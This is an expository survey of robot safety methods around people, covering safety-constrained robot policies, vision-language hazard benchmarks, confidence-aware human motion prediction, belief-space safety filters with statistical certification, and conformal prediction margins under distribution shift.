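W stands for "weak until". The jar must stay down until the robot has closed it, and if the robot never closes it, the jar must stay down throughout.

A robot that does nothing satisfies this specification. Policies not specially trained for the benchmark were safe in 78 to 83 per cent of runs, but in at least half of those safe runs the robot touched no relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore also report how often a policy stays safe once the robot has touched something.

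They used this measure to compare three versions of each policy. The first version's instructions contained no safety limit, the second's stated the limit in ordinary language, and the third's stated it in temporal logic. All three versions learned from the same safe demonstrations, and they tested each with the kind of instruction it was trained on. The Stack tasks required the robot to handle stacked objects without dropping or toppling any.

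| Task and policy | No stated limit | Ordinary language | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π0.5 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 69.2% |
| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 51.4% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 30.3% | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| Stack, π0.5 | 69.7% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Stack, GR00T N1.6 | 38.3% | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| Stack, SmolVLA | 22.2% | 24.6% | 19.2% |

On the Jar tasks, stating the limit helped all three policies, and ordinary language helped more than logic. On the Stack tasks, neither form helped consistently, and both made π0.5 less safe. One possible reason is that "close the jar first" specifies the next step, while "do not topple anything" requires skilled movement, which an instruction cannot provide. Peng and colleagues caution that the two groups of tasks differ in several ways.

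Even on Jar, the policies may have improved without understanding the limit. Every demonstration obeyed it, so the extra words may have helped the policies recognise the task and copy the right movements. A stronger test would change the limit but not the scene, as Tabbara and colleagues did by naming one object and not another.

Other results from *ManiGuard* also suggest weak grounding. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning almost eliminated SmolVLA's safe successes. For π0.5, the largest losses came from changing the colour of the target object or the room in the background, neither of which affected what was safe. Peng and colleagues suggest that the policies had learned behaviour tied to a scene's appearance rather than to the limit.

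They repeated some tasks on a real arm. Simulation predicted well which policies would complete tasks safely, with a correlation of 0.88 across 12 combinations of policy and conditions. The correlation for the rate of safety violations was only 0.09, so simulated violation rates are a poor guide to how often a real robot would do harm.

### What the camera cannot show

All these methods fail if the images lack the relevant information. A cup of scalding tea can look the same as a cup of cold tea. If people label recordings of the hot cup dangerous and identical-looking recordings of the cold cup safe, no classifier can separate them from the images alone. The disagreement check would probably not help, because the scene is familiar and the networks may all predict the same harmless outcome. The robot would need another source of information, such as a temperature sensor or a note from the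 kitchen.

A hazard can also move out of the camera's view. In some of Tabbara and colleagues' block-stacking runs, the safety policy moved part or all of the arm out of the main camera's view, and the filter could no longer properly determine the arm's position. The filter used only the current images, and one that also used earlier images might have worked better.

Poor image quality alone may make robots less safe. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a Romanian news report from November 2026, describes tests by a group called Robocurve. Robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold in 27 per cent of the tests, and in 88 per cent when the researchers deliberately blurred the camera images. The report does not identify the robots' software, so these figures may not apply to the newest models.

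### Sentences with several readings

Tabbara and colleagues also gave their filter an instruction to grasp a cube of a certain colour when the only object of that colour was a cylinder. The robot still followed the intended order in 64 per cent of scenes, apparently by relying on the colour. That is helpful if the user chose the wrong word, but dangerous if the right object is missing and the robot should have stopped.

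In one of Robocurve's tests, the instruction was to stab the object that was not the bread, and the object beside the baguette was a baby doll. The instruction was clear but did not mention the danger. A filter that enforces only stated limits could block this action only if somebody had forbidden it beforehand.

An instruction such as "keep away from the bed" can mean the bed frame, the patient or the space that nurses need around both. If engineers can write a margin for each reading, the filter can enforce them all by taking the smallest:

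combined margin = min{ margin under reading 1, margin under reading 2, … }

A robot can obey every reading it has found of a spoken limit at once. This is safe if one of the readings is correct, but each extra reading leaves the robot less room to move. In a narrow ward it may have no route left and would have to ask which reading the speaker intended.

### Testing common sense about physical danger

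Nobody will label, photograph or describe every hazard on a ward, so developers also want large models to recognise dangers that no one has mentioned. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether 11 vision-language models could at least recognise a failure after it had happened. Each model received images and a limit and had to determine whether the robot had violated the limit. The most accurate model overall, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95.2 per cent of safe scenes but only 56.4 per cent of failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6 per cent of failures but raised false alarms in 64.4 per cent of safe scenes. These models might help people label data, but none was reliable enough to define a failure set.

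Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this kind of common sense more broadly. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the second edition, ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. One part describes a situation in words, another shows a robot's surroundings and gives limits such as how much it may lift, and a third uses video of a developing danger. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), some questions are about which injury is most likely in the current situation, and others are about how severe the injury would be after a particular action. These questions can test whether a model recognises that an action makes a harmless scene dangerous.

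*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, reports that every major model violated the physical limits in ASIMOV-2.0 at least 30 per cent of the time. The results cover GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, so they understate what newer models can do. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped to generate the questions, which may have favoured it.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*, it tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses risky actions or asks a person for help when it should. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google claims "significant gains" for its new reasoning model in following safety instructions and responding to people nearby. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a newer model that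 November and again listed safety among the improvements. These claims of safety improvements come from the models' developer.

A good score on questions about danger also doesn't show that a robot will move safely. Peng and colleagues found that policies trained on safe demonstrations still broke a safety rule in 6 to 21 per cent of their successful runs. Google's models can detect people entering the robot's working area and are designed to stop the robot in response, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A hospital would still need a separate, validated system to keep the robot at a safe distance from people.

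## Predicting people with a model that may be wrong

A robot that keeps its distance from people has to allow for where they may go next. The corridor robot needs a gap of 3.8 metres if the person might keep walking towards it, and 7 metres if she might run. It could often come closer if it knew that she was about to turn off into a ward. Engineers can give the robot a model that predicts such things, but *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, by Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, points out that no model is perfect. A person can always make a move to which the model gave a very low probability, so a plan that looks safe may end in a collision. In their method, the robot compares its predictions with what the person does and relies less on the model when the two disagree.

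### Estimating how well the model fits

The method, from *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), predicts people's movements with the same noisily rational choice formula that robots use to infer rewards. The probability of an action, P(u_H | x, β), is proportional to exp(β Q_H), where Q_H is the total reward, written as G in the reward-inference formula. For somebody walking to a known goal, Fisac and colleagues set Q_H to the negative of the sum of the next step's length and the distance that would then remain, so a step straight towards the goal has the highest value.

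Researchers traditionally call β a rationality coefficient, which suggests that a person with a low value is behaving irrationally. Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's behaviour. If a nurse walks round a puddle that the robot cannot see, she is acting sensibly, but the robot's model fails to explain her path, so the robot should lower β.

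After each step, the robot updates its belief about β by Bayes' rule:

new belief in β ∝ P(u_H | x, β) × old belief in β

Suppose the robot considers only two values, 5 and 0.1, and gives a probability of 0.95 to β = 5. The walker can step towards her goal, with Q_H = 0, or sideways, with Q_H = −1. The probability of a sideways step is 0.0067 if β is 5 and 0.475 if β is 0.1. If she steps sideways, the belief in β = 5 becomes:

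(0.95 × 0.0067) / (0.95 × 0.0067 + 0.05 × 0.475) ≈ 0.21

The forecast widens as a result. After the sideways step, the robot's estimate of the probability that her next step will be sideways rises from 3 to 38 per cent, and the probability that she will take four steps in a row towards the goal falls from 93 to 27 per cent. The robot therefore has to leave much more room beside her.

Confidence in the model returns more slowly than it falls. A direct step is fairly likely even at β = 0.1, so it is only weak evidence that the model works. The walker has to take seven direct steps before the belief in β = 5 returns to 0.95.

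Bayes' rule alone would make the robot too slow to notice a change after a long straight walk. If the walker took another 100 steps straight ahead, she would have to step sideways 16 times before β = 0.1 became more probable. Fisac and colleagues prevent this by moving the belief slightly back towards an even distribution between updates, which gives old observations less weight. If the robot mixes in 5 per cent of that even distribution after every step, its belief in β = 5 settles at about 0.95 however long she walks straight, and a single sideways step still cuts it to about 0.2.

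The robot can estimate the person's goal and β together by keeping a probability for each combination of the two. If it knows about two doors and the walker turns from the first toward the second, it can conclude that she is going to the second. Its confidence in its model stays low only if her path fits neither door.

The method cannot help with a person's first unexpected action. The robot in the example assigned a very low probability to a sideways step until it happened, and at close range one step may be enough for a collision. Lowering β also spreads the forecast only over the actions the engineers included in the model. In the quadcopter example, those actions were standing still and walking at about 1 metre per second, so a person who ran could leave the region covered by even the least confident forecast.

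### Tests with an unseen spill and an unknown goal

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, flew to a goal in the same space. One version of the quadcopter inferred β from about ten possible values. Two others kept β fixed at 10 (very confident) or 0.05 (hardly confident).

When people walked straight to a goal in the quadcopter's model, all three versions performed about equally well. In the second set of walks, people had to go round a coffee spill that was missing from the model. The version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the others. The other two came closer to the person, which is surprising for the least confident version. One possible reason is that a very wide forecast puts little probability in any single place, so flying near the person can seem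 acceptably safe.

In the third set, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which the quadcopter's model did not include as a goal. All three versions kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster. Fisac and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real quadcopter flying around a person.

The planner limited the probability of a collision to 1 per cent. For each moment of a possible path, it added up the forecast probabilities of all the positions from which the person could touch the quadcopter, allowing for the largest error the quadcopter could make in following the path. It rejected the path if any sum was above the limit.

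This limit applies to single moments, because the planner uses the highest risk at any moment as its estimate for the whole path. The planner would accept a path with ten moments of 0.9 per cent risk each, although the total risk could be as high as 9 per cent if the ten risks come from different ways the person might walk. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic. They rely on frequent replanning to catch a growing risk before a collision, which works only if the robot still has time to move away.

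They also assume that the person ignores the robot and expects it to stay out of the way. The replayed walkers could not react to the quadcopter, so the simulations did not test this assumption.

### Faster forecasts and learned predictors

Forecasts are slow to compute if the robot has to consider every position the person could reach and every action they could take from each position. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots in earlier real-world demonstrations had to move slowly for this reason, and that the demonstrations involved at most two people.

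Their version simulates many possible walkers, called particles. Each particle is given a goal and a value of β drawn from the robot's current belief, then takes random steps according to the choice formula. The share of particles that end up in a part of the floor approximates the probability that the person will be there. A graphics processor moves all the particles at once, which is about 300 times faster than an equivalent calculation on an ordinary processor and allows 125 forecasts per second. If the corridor robot and a walker approach each other at a combined 2.4 metres per second, the gap shrinks by only about 2 centimetres between forecasts.

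Lu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot that moved among several people with different goals. In their example, the route planner penalises a position only if the estimated probability of a collision there is at least 10 per cent, ten times the limit in the quadcopter tests. Faster forecasts let the robot react sooner but do not determine how much collision risk the planner allows.

Many newer predictors are neural networks with no list of goals or Q_H. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, adapt β to networks that predict a driver's steering and acceleration as a bell curve. They divide the curve's variance by β, so β = 1 leaves the prediction unchanged and β = 0.03, the lowest value they allowed, makes the standard deviation almost six times as large. The robot then computes everywhere the other car could go in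 the next 3 seconds if its driver uses controls from the middle of the curve.

They tested this on two recorded traffic scenes with unusual manoeuvres. In one, a car started a U-turn from the right-hand lane while a simulated robot car approached at 21 metres per second. With β, the robot car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked smoothly. Without β, it detected the danger at 10 metres but needed 22 metres to stop even with its hardest braking, so it hit the other car. In the other scene, a driver went past a stop sign too early, and the robot car detected the danger at 48 metres with β and 6 metres without it.

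Nakamura and Bansal picked these scenes because the predictor was likely to fail in them, and they tuned the lowest value of β by hand on the same two scenes. The results therefore don't show how often the method would prevent a collision in ordinary traffic. The forecast is also not a worst-case bound, because the range of controls covered only the middle 7.5 per cent of the widened curve at each moment.

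Engineers can also set how much a robot relies on its predictions of people instead of having the robot infer this. *Safe Interaction via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) describes a controller that prepares for worst-case human behavior and has an adjustable safety margin. A smaller margin makes the robot rely more on its predictions. Participants in a user study reported feeling safer with drones that used this controller.

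### Inferring whether a person is responding

Fisac and colleagues argue that ignoring people's reactions to the robot is cautious, because someone who makes way for it only lowers the risk. However, it can make the robot misread cooperation. If the walker steps aside to let the robot pass, a model that expects her to go straight to her goal gives that step a low probability, so β falls and the robot becomes more hesitant even though she has made room for it.

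Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, address this with a model from game theory. A person can be a follower, who chooses the best path given what the robot plans to do, or a leader, who expects the robot to adapt to her. The robot infers her role together with β, which now measures how well either role explains her behaviour. The safety filter uses the result as follows:

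1. It calculates the probability of many possible paths for the person, averaged over the robot's belief about her role and β.
2. It discards the paths with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. It finds the most extreme steering and acceleration in the remaining paths and uses them as the bound on the person's actions.
4. It applies the safe set for that bound, choosing from a collection that the engineers computed in advance.

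If neither role explains her behaviour, β is low and all the paths are about equally probable, so the filter discards hardly any of them and guards against nearly everything she could physically do. This filter becomes less cautious only after there is evidence of cooperation, whereas Inala and colleagues' filter relies from the start on people braking when they have to.

Tian and colleagues tested the filter in simulated driving, with 20 interactions for each type of driver. The table shows how often the filter overrode the robot's planner while the robot merged into a roundabout.

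| Simulated human driver | Override rate, worst-case filter | Override rate, game-theoretic filter |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the robot as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Responds, but less consistently | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, does not respond | 42.1 | 41.7 |

With cooperative drivers, the new filter intervened far less often. With distracted drivers, it was about as cautious as the worst-case filter. Neither filter allowed a collision, and a motorway test gave similar results. But 20 interactions are too few to rule out a substantial risk. A filter with a 14 per cent chance of a collision in each interaction would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 interactions without one.

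With β removed from the method, the robot relied completely on its model of cooperation and collided with distracted drivers in 25 per cent of interactions. With β restored but the two roles removed, it never collided, but its override rate with cooperative drivers was 24.7, slightly above that of the worst-case filter.

The researchers also compared the filters with 200 recorded interactions between real drivers. The drivers sometimes entered states that the new filter classifies as unsafe, though less often than they entered states that the worst-case filter classifies as unsafe. Some of those states may have been harmless, so the new filter could still be too restrictive. The recordings cannot show how the drivers would have reacted to a robot.

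### Making the belief part of the state

The filters described so far treat what the robot knows as fixed while they calculate the safe set. If the robot currently predicts that a driver will stay in her lane, the calculation assumes that she always will, even though the robot will keep learning during the encounter. Bajcsy's dissertation treats the robot's learning as a dynamical system driven by data about people, which lets engineers calculate what the robot could learn and how quickly.

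Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, build a safety filter on this idea. The state now contains both the physical state x and the robot's belief b, and the equation for the value function becomes:

V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over u_R of min over u_H in U(x, b) of V(next x, next b) }

As in an ordinary reachability calculation, the robot chooses the best action against the worst human response. Here, however, the person can choose only from U(x, b), the set of actions possible under at least one hypothesis whose probability is at or above a threshold set by the designer, such as 0.2. The filter excludes hypotheses below the threshold but restores them if their probability recovers. The equation includes the next belief, so the calculation accounts for these changes in advance.

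In the corridor, the robot might have two hypotheses, that the person will only walk (at up to 1.4 metres per second) or that she may run (at up to 3). Suppose the second has a probability of 0.1, and that her behaviour would need at least half a second to raise it to 0.2. A filter that ignored running altogether would start braking at a gap of 3.8 metres, and one that always guarded against running would start at 7. The belief-space filter allows for half a second of walking and then 1.5 seconds of running while the robot brakes:

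0.5 × 1.4 + 1.5 × 3 + 1 = 6.2 metres

The saving is small here because the person can raise the robot's suspicion quickly and because the robot takes so long to stop.

The equation also gives the robot a reason to seek information. In one simulation, a car approached a person who might have been a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The person kept switching between movements typical of each. The car turned left, which led the person to make a movement that only a pedestrian could make. Since a pedestrian could not come back quickly, the car then had time to turn right and pass in front.

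Hu and colleagues first solved a simplified version of this encounter on a grid, where the value function is close to exact. In 1,000 trials, the belief-space method had no failures and took 4.7 seconds on average. Guarding against both hypotheses throughout also had no failures but took 6.3 seconds. Dropping unlikely hypotheses without planning for their return led to failures in 3.1 per cent of trials.

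### A pedestrian who tries to mislead the robot

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) reports results for a fuller version of the crossing, in which the person also has nine possible goals. The state has 18 dimensions, too many for a grid, so a neural network approximates V. The simulated person was trained with reinforcement learning to cause failures, which it did partly by keeping the robot's belief close to even. A failure meant that the robot hit the person or left the road. Over 1,000 trials, the belief-space filter was safe in 94.3 per cent and completed the task in 99.8 per cent. A filter that used only the physical state was safe in 77.7 per cent and completed the task in 37.6 per cent.

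The completion rates seem to count every trial that did not time out, including those that ended in a failure. *Deception Game* reports matching failure rates, and also reports that 5.9 per cent of trials failed or timed out with the belief-space method and 84.6 per cent with the other. The robot therefore finished safely in 94.1 per cent of trials with the belief-space method and 15.4 per cent with the other.

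The physical-state filter failed more often even though it guards against more behaviour. Many of its failures probably came from errors in its neural network, or from trials that started outside its smaller safe set. In the simplified version, where the calculation was close to exact, guarding against everything produced no failures.

Hu and colleagues repeated the test with people who behaved differently:

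| Simulated person | Failed, belief-space | Failed, physical state only | Failed or timed out, belief-space | Failed or timed out, physical state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, limited to actions the robot considers plausible | 5.7% | 22.3% | 5.9% | 84.6% |
| Hostile, without this limit | 36.4% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 84.4% |
| Hostile, but does not exploit the robot's belief | 1.0% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 81.2% |
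| Walks towards a goal with some random variation | 0.5% | 5.2% | 0.7% | 54.5% |

The method's main assumption, which Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, is that whatever the person does next must be possible under a hypothesis that the robot has not set aside. In the second row, the hostile person could break this assumption, and the belief-space method failed more than four times as often as the physical-state method. Ordinary people are unlikely to plan such deception, but they could break the assumption by accident, for example if the robot's belief lags behind a sudden change or if the designer has set the threshold too high.

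Lowering the threshold makes the method more cautious and safer against wrong inferences. At zero, the filter never sets a hypothesis aside, so it is the same as an ordinary worst-case filter over all hypotheses.

### Certifying a filter by counting failures

The neural network's errors also mean that the equation no longer guarantees safety. Hu therefore certifies the trained filter with a statistical test. The engineer draws N random starting states from the learned safe set, simulates an encounter from each and counts the failures, k. The next step is to find a failure probability p for which:

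sum from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N − i) ≤ δ

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure probability is p. When it is no larger than δ, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − δ that the true failure probability is at most p.

With no failures, the condition is (1 − p)^N ≤ δ. To certify a failure probability of at most 1 per cent with δ = 0.00001, the engineer needs 1,146 runs without a failure, because 0.99¹¹⁴⁶ is just under 0.00001. With δ = 0.05, 299 runs would be enough. Raising the confidence therefore takes fairly few extra runs, but certifying a much lower failure probability takes far more. Certifying at most one failure in a million encounters with δ = 0.00001 would take about 11.5 million runs without a failure.

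Hu's filter failed in 438 of 20,000 runs, or 2.19 per cent. With δ = 0.00001, this certifies the filter as safe in at least 97.34 per cent of encounters. The robot's inference was wrong if the person took an action outside U(x, b). This happened in only 475 runs, but 338 of them failed.

Requiring a larger V at the start improves the certificate by shrinking the safe set. Raising the requirement from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified safety level to 98.7 per cent. But this excludes many states in which the robot would have been safe, so Hu instead uses a separate classifier, trained on a million simulated starts, to exclude starts from which inference is likely to fail. On test data the classifier rejected 4.67 per cent of starts and misclassified 0.92 per cent.

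In 20,000 new runs from the remaining starts, 107 failed, and the certified safety level rose to 99.21 per cent. Inference was wrong in 101 of those failures, so the classifier had missed some of the cases it was meant to catch. It also seems to have removed other difficult starts, since failures with correct inference fell from 100 to 6.

The higher figure applies only to encounters that the robot accepts. When it rejects one, it has to hand control to a person or switch to a more cautious filter, and the overall risk depends on how well that works. If the robot rejected 4.67 per cent of encounters and the fallback failed in a tenth of them, the overall bound on failures would be about 1.2 per cent instead of 0.79 per cent. A robot in a corridor may have no time to hand over control if it meets someone coming round a corner.

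Both certificates hold for the one simulated opponent that Hu used in the runs. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent. The low failure rate with ordinary goal-seeking walkers supports that expectation, but it is not part of the proof. A different opponent could cause many more failures. In the 2023 tests, which used other starting states, the hostile person who could break the inference hypothesis caused failures in 36.4 per cent of trials.

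The proof also assumes that the filter does not change how people behave. Hu notes that this may not hold when the robot's filtered actions strongly influence the other person. If hospital staff learn that the robot always gives way and start cutting in front of it, the 20,000 simulated runs no longer represent the encounters the robot will have.

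## Safety margins calibrated on past errors

When a robot loses confidence in its model of a person, the choice formula determines how far its forecast widens. Engineers can instead measure how far a predictor's forecasts were off in past encounters and add a safety margin that would have covered the error in most of them. This approach, conformal prediction, works with any predictor and doesn't require a theory of why people deviate from their forecast paths. Its guarantee assumes that the next encounter is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

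### From past errors to a distance

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, divides the recordings into two sets. Engineers train the predictor on one set and use the other, the calibration set, only to measure its errors. For the corridor robot, the steps are:

1. Forecast the person's path in each of the N calibration recordings.
2. For each recording, note the largest distance between the forecast position and the real one at any moment.
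3. Sort these N errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the k-th smallest, where k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Add this distance to the clearance the robot keeps from the person's forecast position.

With 99 recordings and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 0.6 metres and the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people. The robot then plans to stay at least 1.1 metres from every forecast position. If the walker is within 0.6 metres of her forecast position, the real gap is at least 0.5 metres.

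If the new encounter is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. The margin is large enough if the new error is among the 95 smallest, which happens with probability 95/100. This guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but the margin is then larger. The errors don't have to be distances, so engineers can use the same method to choose among actions that a language model proposes.

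With 18 recordings, k is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th error. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, add infinity to the end of the list, so the margin is infinite. Even the largest recorded error would be too small a margin, because a new error exceeds it with probability 1/19, or 5.3 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent allowed. With 19 recordings, k is exactly 19, and the margin is the largest recorded error. A miss rate of 0.001 requires at least 999 recordings.

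A single margin for the whole path is wasteful because forecasts for the next second are usually better than forecasts for five seconds ahead. Lindemann and colleagues calculate a separate margin for each time step and divide the allowed miss rate among the steps. With 20 steps and a total miss rate of 0.05, each step gets 0.0025, which requires at least 399 recordings. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) divide each error by a typical error for that step and take the largest result for each path. If the calibrated value is 2.5 and the typical errors are 0.1 metres after one second and 0.4 metres after four, the margins are 0.25 metres and 1 metre.

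Dividing the miss rate among the steps is cautious because it allows for the case where misses at different steps never happen on the same path. Lindemann and colleagues tested their margins on simulated scenes with three pedestrians, using 2,000 calibration recordings. The margins held throughout 498 of 500 test scenes, or 99.6 per cent, against a target of 95 per cent. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) describes a method with tighter regions, which contained 973 of 1,000 test paths, compared with 984 for the earlier method. In one example, the robot had a safe route to its target with the tighter regions but no permitted plan with the earlier ones.

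Lindemann and colleagues also simulated a car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians. The car recalculated its plan twice a second and broke its required clearance in 1 of 100 runs. They take this as confirming their theorem, which allows failures in up to 5 per cent of runs. But the theorem requires a permitted plan at every step, and they let the planner relax the clearance when it couldn't find such a plan. They also lacked the data to divide the miss rate among all 60 steps of the crossing, so they divided it among 30. The result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the controller they tested.

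The same method can apply to individual parts of the body. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) forecasts the positions of a person's joints from camera images, calculates a region for each joint and passes the regions to a safety filter.

### What the 95 per cent averages over

The probability averages over both the calibration recordings and the new encounter, so one hospital's margin may hold less than 95 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that its margin will hold at least 95 per cent of the time, a hospital has to use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th.

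Neither margin is guaranteed to be large enough for a particular person. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Robust Validation* (2020) that the standard guarantee doesn't hold for each kind of case separately. Suppose the four recorded errors above the corridor robot's margin came from the only four patients with walking frames, who had stopped to rest. The margin will then probably be too small for the next patient with a frame as well.

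The hospital could calibrate a separate margin for patients with frames, but it would need at least 19 recordings of them, and the robot would have to recognise a frame. A group margin doesn't work for somebody whose behaviour is unlike any group in the data. The robot would have to record that person many times before it could calculate a personal margin, and its first encounter with her may already be dangerous.

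### Moving to another ward

Suppose the hospital moves the robot from this ward, where 4 per cent of walkers use frames, to a rehabilitation ward where 20 per cent do. If the margin is large enough for 99 per cent of people without frames but for nobody with one, its success rate falls from 95 per cent to 79 per cent. Large errors are more common on the new ward, so the new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The formula still gives 0.6 metres because it doesn't take the new ward into account.

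Testing the margin on more recordings from the first ward wouldn't reveal the problem. Cauchois and colleagues explain that splitting one dataset at random makes the two parts artificially exchangeable. They tested margins meant to hold 95 per cent of the time on nine public datasets. When they gave more weight to test cases at one end of the main direction in which the inputs varied, the margins often fell short of 95 per cent, sometimes by a lot, even for small shifts. The datasets weren't about robots, but the pedestrian tests above have the same weakness because their calibration and test paths came from the same simulated scene.

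### Changing the margin after each miss

If the robot can check its forecasts while it works, it can adjust its margin. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α in the margin formula with a working miss rate, a. After each step they update it:

new a = old a + γ(α − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the person was outside the predicted region and 0 otherwise. The step size, γ, controls how quickly the margin changes. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers *a* by 0.0095 and widens the margin. A correct forecast raises *a* by 0.0005, so it takes 19 correct forecasts to undo one miss.

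If the robot starts at a = 0.05 and misses five times in a row, a falls to 0.0025. With 99 recorded errors, the margin is then infinite, and the robot can't rule out any position for the person. The margin becomes finite again only after fifteen correct steps. If the robot stops whenever the margin is infinite, it would block the corridor during that time.

Gibbs and Candès prove a bound that holds for any sequence of data, whatever the shift:

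|share of misses over T steps − α| ≤ (max{a₁, 1 − a₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

Here a₁ is the starting value of a. If it is 0.05, the bound after 1,000 steps is:

(0.95 + 0.01) / (1,000 × 0.01) = 0.096

This gap is almost twice the target miss rate, but nearly all of it is room for too few misses rather than too many. When a is negative, the margin is infinite and the robot cannot miss, so a never falls below −γ. If a starts at 0.05, the robot can have at most 56 misses (5.6 per cent of steps), 6 more than the expected 50.

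The bound applies to an average over time, so it doesn't limit when those misses happen. Suppose the robot keeps its original 99 recorded errors and makes 900 correct forecasts in a row because the people in the corridor are standing still. The working miss rate rises to 0.5, which reduces the margin to the 50th smallest error. If hurrying staff then fill the corridor, the robot could miss 52 times in a row before the margin becomes infinite. If its next 48 forecasts were correct, it would have missed in 5.2 per cent of 1,000 steps, close to its target.

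A larger γ makes the robot respond faster but makes the margin less stable. With γ = 0.1, a single miss takes a from 0.05 to −0.045, which makes the margin infinite. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four stocks on which a fixed margin clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive margin stayed close to its 90 per cent target over two-year periods. The method had years of daily outcomes to adjust to in that test, whereas a robot may have only a few seconds with each walker.

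*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the standard one, but adaptive margins are still useful for a robot that keeps moving among people. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024), for example, uses them to build a safety filter while the robot is running.

### Allowing for a shift of limited size

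Robust conformal prediction enlarges the margin before anything goes wrong. The engineer chooses a limit on how much the distribution of errors may change, and the method finds a margin large enough for every distribution within that limit. Cauchois and colleagues prove that, for their measures of change, this margin is a higher percentile of the past errors.

The arithmetic is easiest with total variation distance, r, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Rahaman and colleagues show that the required percentile rises from 1 − α to 1 − α + r. If α is 0.05 and r is 0.02, a margin that covers 97 per cent of the old errors must cover at least 95 per cent of the new ones. With 99 recordings, the robot uses the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th, or the largest error if r is 0.04.

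When r reaches 0.05, no finite margin is enough, however many recordings the engineers have, because the limit allows errors of any size in 5 per cent of encounters. The move to the rehabilitation ward is a much larger shift. It raises the probability of an error above 0.6 metres from 5 to 21 per cent, so r is at least 0.16.

If instead everybody becomes slightly harder to predict, and no error grows by more than 10 centimetres, adding 10 centimetres to the margin is enough. A newer measure of shift, which Rahaman and colleagues also describe, combines the two corrections. Raising the percentile allows for a few people who behave very differently, and adding a fixed distance allows for small changes in everyone else.

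The guarantee holds only if the real shift is within the chosen limit. If the engineer sets the limit at r = 0.02 but the true shift is 0.06, the margin may hold in only 91 per cent of encounters. Cauchois and colleagues offer a method for estimating a plausible limit, but they call the method heuristic.

### Simulating the new environment

The correction can be smaller if the calibration data already resemble the new environment. Rahaman and colleagues generate such data with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. They assume the robot can observe a quantity that summarises how the environment has changed, such as traffic density or visibility. They train the model on data from several environments to generate prediction errors typical of each value of this quantity. In use, the robot measures the quantity, generates errors for that value and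 calculates a margin from them. It then adds a robust correction because the generated errors won't match the real ones exactly.

The method's test used a simulated two-lane corridor, where a robot had to avoid two other moving agents, one of them coming towards it in its own lane. In ten test environments, the other agents moved slightly faster than in the original calibration data and headed for goals that were progressively further to the side. The diffusion model learned from five of these environments. The observed quantity was the agents' average sideways speed, and the target was a 90 per cent chance of safety over the whole run.

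Rahaman and colleagues compared four margins. The first came from the original environment alone, and the robot often violated the safety requirement when it followed its first plan without updating it. The second used generated errors without a correction and also led to violations. The other two added corrections calculated in different ways, and both kept the robot almost perfectly safe and met the prediction target in all ten environments. Frequent replanning made even the uncorrected margins safer, because the robot could respond when an agent left its predicted region.

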